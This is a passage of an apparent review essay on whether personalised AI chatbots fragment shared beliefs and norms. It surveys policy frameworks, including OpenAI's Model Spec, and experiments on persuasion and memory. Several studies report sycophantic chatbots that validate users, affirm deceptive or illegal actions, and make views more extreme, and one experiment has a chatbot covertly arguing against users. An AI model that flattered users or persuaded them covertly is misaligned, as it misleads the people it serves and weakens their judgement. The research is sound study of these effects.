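A restriction forbids the model from doing something, while a requirement obliges it to do something. For example, a company might require its model to present several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal. Requirements are the part of the framework that most directly addresses fragmentation, but Tier One contains only restrictions. A rule about multiple viewpoints would therefore belong in Tier Two, where it is optional, and a company that expected users to prefer agreement could leave it out.

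Kirk and colleagues also suggest that models might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. In countries where fascist opinions are legal, the company would decide whether to apply this limit too. They leave open what principles companies should use to set their own bounds. They acknowledge that their framework assumes responsible or regulated companies, while anyone with the skill and computing power can run an openly released model without such limits.

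Gârbacea proposes limiting personalisation according to who bears the consequences. Style, tone, length and level of expertise mainly affect the user, so the user should control them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm others should be the same for everyone. Value-laden and emotionally charged topics fall in between, and models may personalise responses on them only with transparency, user control and active safeguards. Users should also be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them.

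But advice about how to behave nearly always affects someone else. The answer to the flatmates' question about rent affects both of them, and advice about disciplining a child or reporting a colleague affects the child or the colleague. If every answer that affects others had to be the same for everyone, little beyond style could be personalised. If such answers go in the middle category instead, the result depends almost entirely on the safeguards, which Gârbacea describes only in general terms.

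OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, combines firm limits with freedom for users. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that root-level rules, the highest level, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weaker defaults that can give way without an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already separated root-level rules from defaults.

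Several parts of the new version of OpenAI's rulebook are relevant to fragmentation. OpenAI dropped most of its style rules, which leaves style largely to users. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It should approach questions objectively unless a user asks it to take a side. OpenAI also added a default about following relevant social norms, and guidance on using past chats and memories. Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against models that aim for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. For instance, if a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret sending it, but the user decides whether to send it.

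A model that followed this guidance would be less likely to drift towards its user's opinions unasked, but people who want an assistant that argues their side could still have one. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The company has invited the public to say where they disagree, but it still writes the rules itself. In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) made the same complaint about alignment in general: hundreds of millions of people with different values use these models, but typically a few developers or researchers decide which norms the models follow.

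### Whether limits can cover beliefs

The law is a reasonable way to limit harms such as bomb-making instructions, because legislatures are accountable and courts can hear disputes. Legal limits are harder to set for beliefs, because a government that dictated chatbots' political claims could do more damage than fragmentation. Accuracy requirements are workable for settled facts, such as who won an election, but they can't stop two models from giving their users different selections of true facts.

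Gârbacea's answer is to satisfy users' preferences subject to "epistemic diversity constraints", which would guarantee that everyone meets opposing views. In the notation of the weighted sum, a system would choose its answers a₁, ..., aₙ over many conversations to

maximise U(a₁) + ... + U(aₙ), subject to (v(a₁) + ... + v(aₙ))/n ≥ k,

where v scores how fairly an answer treats opposing views and k is the minimum average. This formula is only one way to make the idea precise, since the paper doesn't define a measure of diversity. Someone would have to decide which opposing views deserve space. Most people would include both sides of an argument about taxes, but not a claim that vaccines contain microchips.

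Diversity also doesn't guarantee common ground. Suppose there are three good arguments for a policy, numbered 1 to 3, and three against it, numbered 4 to 6. One user reads arguments 1 and 4, another reads 2 and 5, and a third reads 3 and 6. Each has seen one argument from each side, but no two users have read the same argument. To give them something in common, the model would need to start every answer with the same core, perhaps the two strongest arguments on each side, and personalise only the rest. Whoever chose that core would have much the same power as the newspaper editors whose decline Abiri describes.

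Abiri would give local communities a say in such choices by involving civil society groups in setting and applying the rules. This could increase trust in the rules and would preserve common ground within each community, though not necessarily between communities. Abiri also argues that Europe's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suits this problem better than its AI Act, which focuses on measurable risks. A decline in shared knowledge is hard to trace to a particular answer, so a law aimed at harmful outputs may miss it.

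Limits on how a model answers are easier to defend than limits on what it concludes. People who disagree about a tax could still accept that everyone's answers should include the same basic figures and the main objection. An auditor could check this by asking the same question under many profiles and comparing the factual claims in the answers. Developers could also add a button that shows how the model would have answered without the user's profile. This would give people part of the comparison that Milano and colleagues found missing from targeted advertising, although those who most need it might never use the button.

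## Evidence on whether personalised models push people apart

Testing directly whether personalised models push people apart would need a long experiment in which some people use a personalised model, some use a shared one and some use none. An audit of a model's answers can't show whether its users are growing apart. Each experiment so far covers part of that design, and a mathematical model helps identify what to look for.

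### Five days of relationship advice

For *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the control group, the model kept nothing from one day to the next. In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events, which all three groups filled in.

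Participants in the memory and survey groups agreed much more strongly that the model seemed to know them (d = 0.67 and 0.79). Cohen's d divides a difference by the typical variation in people's answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For the daily measures, the researchers excluded stable differences between people from that variation, which makes the effects look somewhat larger than they would under the usual calculation.

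The table shows how far each personalised group differed from the control group. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Memory group | Survey group |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model, averaged over the five days | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Disclosure, as participants reported it at the end | 0.00 | −0.05 |
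| Would act on the model's advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Comfortable asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23* | −0.16* |
| Acceptable to seek care from chatbots | −0.16* | −0.03 |
| Acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Acceptable to share intimate information with AI | −0.09 | −0.11 |

Most of these differences are close to zero. The results with asterisks come from exploratory analyses, and the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they examined, so one or two may be due to chance.

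Repeated use mattered more. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-step scale (d = 0.19), at about the same rate in all three groups. Participants also described their conversations as deeper each day (d = 0.12). The order of topics may explain some of this, since the first is the elements of a healthy relationship and a past hurt doesn't come up until the fourth.

To measure reliance, the researchers offered participants a bonus for listing possible uses of a paperclip and supplied 20 suggestions, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Personalisation didn't make people accept more of the impossible suggestions, but it may have led them to reveal more about themselves. An automated count of personal details in participants' messages averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group (d = 0.25), just short of statistical significance. The memory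 group didn't report having disclosed more, so people may not notice when they tell more to a model that remembers them.

The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions for personalising answers may explain the first-day result for advice. On that day, these instructions were the only difference between the memory group's model and the control group's. The researchers also suggest that people may resent a model that seems to know them before they have built any rapport with it, but this explanation fits the memory group poorly because its model had no memories yet. Participants became more willing to follow the advice as the week went on, and the survey group largely caught up.

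Views about what is acceptable to do with chatbots are the closest measure of the norms that concern critics of personalisation. Across all participants, acceptance rose by 0.17 points for seeking advice, 0.45 for care, 0.47 for friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information. Personalisation slightly reduced the increases for advice and care. People who used a model with no information about them ended up the most accepting of chatbot advice.

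By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend (d = 0.62), an expert such as a therapist (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26). Comfort with human advisers had fallen in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group, which ended more comfortable with experts than the control group (d = 0.29). The researchers suggest that a model that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and less like a machine than one working from a questionnaire, so it can more easily replace a person. They didn't test this explanation. No group went without AI, so the decline could also come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

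### Averages and gaps

Fragmentation concerns the differences between people, which an average can hide. Suppose two people rate how acceptable it is to seek emotional support from a chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7, and they start at 3 and 5. If both ratings rise by one point, the average rises from 4 to 5, but the gap between them stays at 2. If one rating falls to 1 and the other rises to 7, the average stays at 4, but the gap triples to 6. The trial's main results are all differences in averages, so they can't show whether people moved further apart.

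In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. In an exploratory reading of the conversations, people with moderate views seemed easier to persuade, while some with extreme views appeared to become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. If this pattern holds, a chatbot could move the average view towards its own position while the people furthest from that position move further away.

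The DeepMind trial's statistical model estimated how much the daily trends varied between participants. If those trends follow a bell curve, roughly three in ten participants grew less close to the chatbot, even though average closeness rose. The same estimates imply that participants' closeness ratings became more spread out over the five days, while their willingness to act on the chatbot's advice became more similar. However, *Tailored to you* reports these estimates for all three groups combined, so they don't show whether personalisation contributed to either change.

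Comparing spreads also takes many more people than comparing averages. With about 330 people in each group, as in this trial, a simple comparison of final answers would reliably detect only differences in spread of about 17% or more. Detecting a 5% difference would take around 3,300 people per group. A more efficient method is to record which way people lean at the start, then measure whether the two sides end up closer together or further apart.

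### When writers and models adapt to each other

Personalisation could also preserve differences that a shared model would remove. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this possibility mathematically for writing style. It represents a style as a set of probabilities, such as how often a writer uses "but", "however" or "yet" to mark a contrast.

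In each round, a writer sees the language model's suggestions and moves towards a mixture of their own preferred style and the model's, where λ is the model's share. The model then learns from what people have written. A share ρ of this feedback comes from its own user and the rest from the average of all users. At ρ = 0, every model receives the same feedback, so in the long run they all become the same. At ρ = 1, each model learns only from its own user.

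Take two writers whose preferred styles are 1 apart, and suppose both have the same λ. Let g be the gap between the writers once everything has settled, and m the gap between their models. Then

g = (1 − λ) × 1 + λ·m, and m = ρ·g.

The second equation is so short because the average of all users is the same for both models and adds nothing to the gap between them. Substituting it into the first gives

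g = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ).

Thejaswi and colleagues prove that this holds for every pair of writers in a population of any size, if everyone has the same λ. The table shows the result when writers adopt 60% of the model's style.

| ρ (how personal the models are) | Final gap between the models | Final gap between the writers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a shared model, the difference between the writers' styles shrinks by 60%. It would disappear only if they adopted the model's style completely. With fully personal models, the difference doesn't shrink, because each model comes to write like its user and so stops changing the user's style. Retraining a shared model on its users' writing changes the style they converge on but not how much they still differ.

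How fast people and models adapt doesn't affect the final gap, but it does affect how long an experiment needs to run. All the models start out the same. If ρ = 1 and everyone adapts fully in each round, the gap first falls from 1 to 0.40, then recovers to 0.64, 0.78 and 0.87. Someone who stopped the experiment after the first round would conclude that personalised models make people write more alike, although in the long run the models leave people's differences intact.

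The result assumes that everyone is equally willing to adopt the model's style and, more importantly here, that each writer's preferred style never changes. If preferred styles are fixed and models only copy what people write, the gap can never exceed 1. The mathematics can therefore show personalisation preserving differences, but not creating them.

A personalised model can widen the differences between people if it exaggerates its user's position. The paper doesn't cover this case, but a small change to its setup shows the effect. Suppose the trait has an open-ended scale and each model exaggerates its user's position by 20%, so that m = 1.2g. With λ = 0.6, the final gap between the writers is 0.4 / (1 − 0.72), or about 1.43, compared with 1 if they used no model. If each model reflected its user's position without exaggerating it, the gap would stay at 1.

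Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much of a shared model's style writers would choose to adopt. In this part of the analysis, writers benefit from sounding polished, lose something by abandoning their own style, and enjoy standing out from others. If these three considerations have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the writers are otherwise alike, each adopts two thirds of the model's style. Adopting half would be best for the group and would make it 2.25 times as diverse, measured by the average squared distance between styles. Writers conform too much because they aren't rewarded for the way their distinctive styles help others stand out. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues described polarisation as a harm that personalisation imposes on other people, but in this analysis conforming to a shared model also harms others.

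### How alike people's writing becomes

In simulations with 100 writers, final diversity was three times as high with fully personal models as with models that all learned from the same feedback. These simulations used invented parameters, and nobody has yet estimated λ or ρ from people's actual writing.

There is better evidence that AI assistance makes people's writing more alike. Thejaswi and colleagues cite Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, who found that AI suggestions shift writing towards Western styles. They also cite Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, who found a similar loss of variety in people's creative ideas. Other researchers have found that words typical of language models have become more common in scientific articles. These results fit the shared-model case, but a fair test of personalisation would follow the same writers over months as they used shared and personalised assistants.

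Similar style doesn't imply similar opinions, and some standardisation is useful. The concern about shared models is that they pull everyone's opinions in the same direction. Most of the larger models lean slightly to the left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), although the same model can be more right-wing on immigration and more left-wing on reproductive rights. The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that models' answers also vary much less than people's preferences. If people converged on those answers, they would have more in common, but many would have given up views they had good reasons to hold.

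### Tailored and long-running persuasion

Several large experiments have measured how far chatbots can change political opinions. The biggest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 UK adults talked to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. For some participants, the model had personal information, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. In other versions, the researchers trained the model on data that also included people's age, gender and political views.

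Personalisation made the models more persuasive by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. A model told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Unpersonalised models could also adapt to what participants said during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the effect of having more information about them beforehand.

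*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2024 experiment in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. But the larger experiment covered far more issues and used real conversations, so it is probably a better guide to chatbots.

A small effect on persuasion doesn't mean personalisation has a small effect on fragmentation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model a position to argue for and measured how far people moved towards it, whereas the fragmentation argument is about models that take their position from the user. If a government or company used tailored arguments to win everyone over to one position, opinions would become more alike.

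Those conversations also lasted only nine minutes on average. To study a longer period, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began covertly arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It argued against whatever view the person held, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening.

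After eight weeks, these participants had moved towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects were equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, and 40% of participants never encountered it. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants who saw more mentions weren't more persuaded.

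This experiment provides little direct evidence about fragmentation, because a chatbot that argues against everyone's view should bring people's views closer together. The gap did narrow slightly, as opponents of basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters moved 0.022 away from it.

A chatbot that reinforces people's views would also have few chances to do so on most political questions. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026. About 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only 0.5% concerned elections or voting. People may ask more often about how to treat a partner, a flatmate or a colleague, so a chatbot could have more chances to reinforce norms of conduct than opinions about policy.

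Reinforcement of a user's views may also be harder to notice than disagreement. Participants whose chatbot covertly disagreed with them were slightly more likely to call it biased, and less willing to keep using it. A chatbot that agreed with them might not have caused either reaction.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

A model can give people different answers without storing anything about them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or asking whether they are getting shorter. The answer is likely to be yes either way, so two people who use the same model but start with opposite hunches could both come away believing they were right.

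*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a chatbot that validated their views made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that challenged those views had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A model could therefore stop flattering people and still push them apart through the facts it selects.

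This is the clearest experimental support for the fragmentation argument, because people on opposite sides of an issue move further apart if both become more extreme. But the researchers had instructed these chatbots to agree or disagree. Ordinary models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, according to a later paper by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann.

The effect on norms of conduct may be similar. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair a conflict. If both flatmates in a dispute over rent consulted such a model, each might be less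 willing to take the first step towards settling it. The experiments compared the sycophantic model with one designed to avoid sycophancy, so they don't show whether people would have behaved better without AI.

People also need a reasonably accurate idea of what others think. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults discussed an issue with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. An agreeing chatbot from their own party is the closest to an echo chamber. Compared with this, talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced the difference in warmth towards the two parties by 11% and the perceived gap between the parties' positions on the issue by 19%. Most of these effects had disappeared a month later.

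The conversations didn't measurably change participants' own positions. A chatbot from their own party that agreed with them didn't leave people with more extreme opinions than the other three chatbots did. However, each conversation had at most four exchanges. Every group also talked to a chatbot, so Kim and colleagues can't tell whether the echo-chamber condition made partisan feelings worse or failed to improve them. People were less satisfied with conversations that challenged their expectations, which suggests that a system trained on their ratings would tend to avoid such conversations.

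Agreement can have social benefits too. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) studied how people discussed an issue with one another after talking to a chatbot. A chatbot that reinforced their views seemed to make the discussion more affirming in tone, while one that opposed their views encouraged them to reconsider their assumptions. People who feel secure in their opinions may therefore be easier to talk to, even if they are less likely to change their minds.

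### Why sycophantic advice can bring people together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most direct measurement of whether AI advice pushes people apart. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some consulted a chatbot, and others consulted a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

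The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone. The two sides converged in ten of the 30 tasks and diverged in one, counting only results that were at least marginally significant. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the advice to increase the gap.

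Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn from the information in the advice and partly correct for its bias. Suppose, for example, that the best estimate of a share price is 50, and two people start with guesses of 30 and 70. A sycophantic model shifts its estimate by 10 towards each person's guess and gives them 40 and 60. If both accept these answers, the gap between them falls from 40 to 20. If they expect this bias and correct for it, they both arrive at 50. If the model shifts by 15 but they still correct for only 10, they end up at 45 and 55. To push them apart, the model would have to give each of them a number more extreme than their own guess, as when models exaggerate their users' positions.

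Consistent with this account, convergence was larger when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a greater share of opposing arguments, and among people who used AI at least weekly. The experiment also offers some reassurance about market pressure, because participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the finding that people prefer agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, since they may like some validation but not too much.

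These were mostly economic decisions, though, and people probably find it easier to give up an initial leaning about a share price than a moral or political conviction. The chatbot also knew little about the participants beyond what they told it in the conversation. Both sides consulted the same underlying model, so they may have converged because they received some of the same facts. A model that had learned over months which facts a person likes to hear might leave out the ones that brought the two sides together, and the person would find it hard to judge how much to correct for this. *Tailored to you* also suggests future research on the combination of personalisation and sycophancy. Researchers could repeat the experiment with models that each participant had already used for several months, and compare the final gap between the two sides with the gap among people who used a shared model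 or decided alone.
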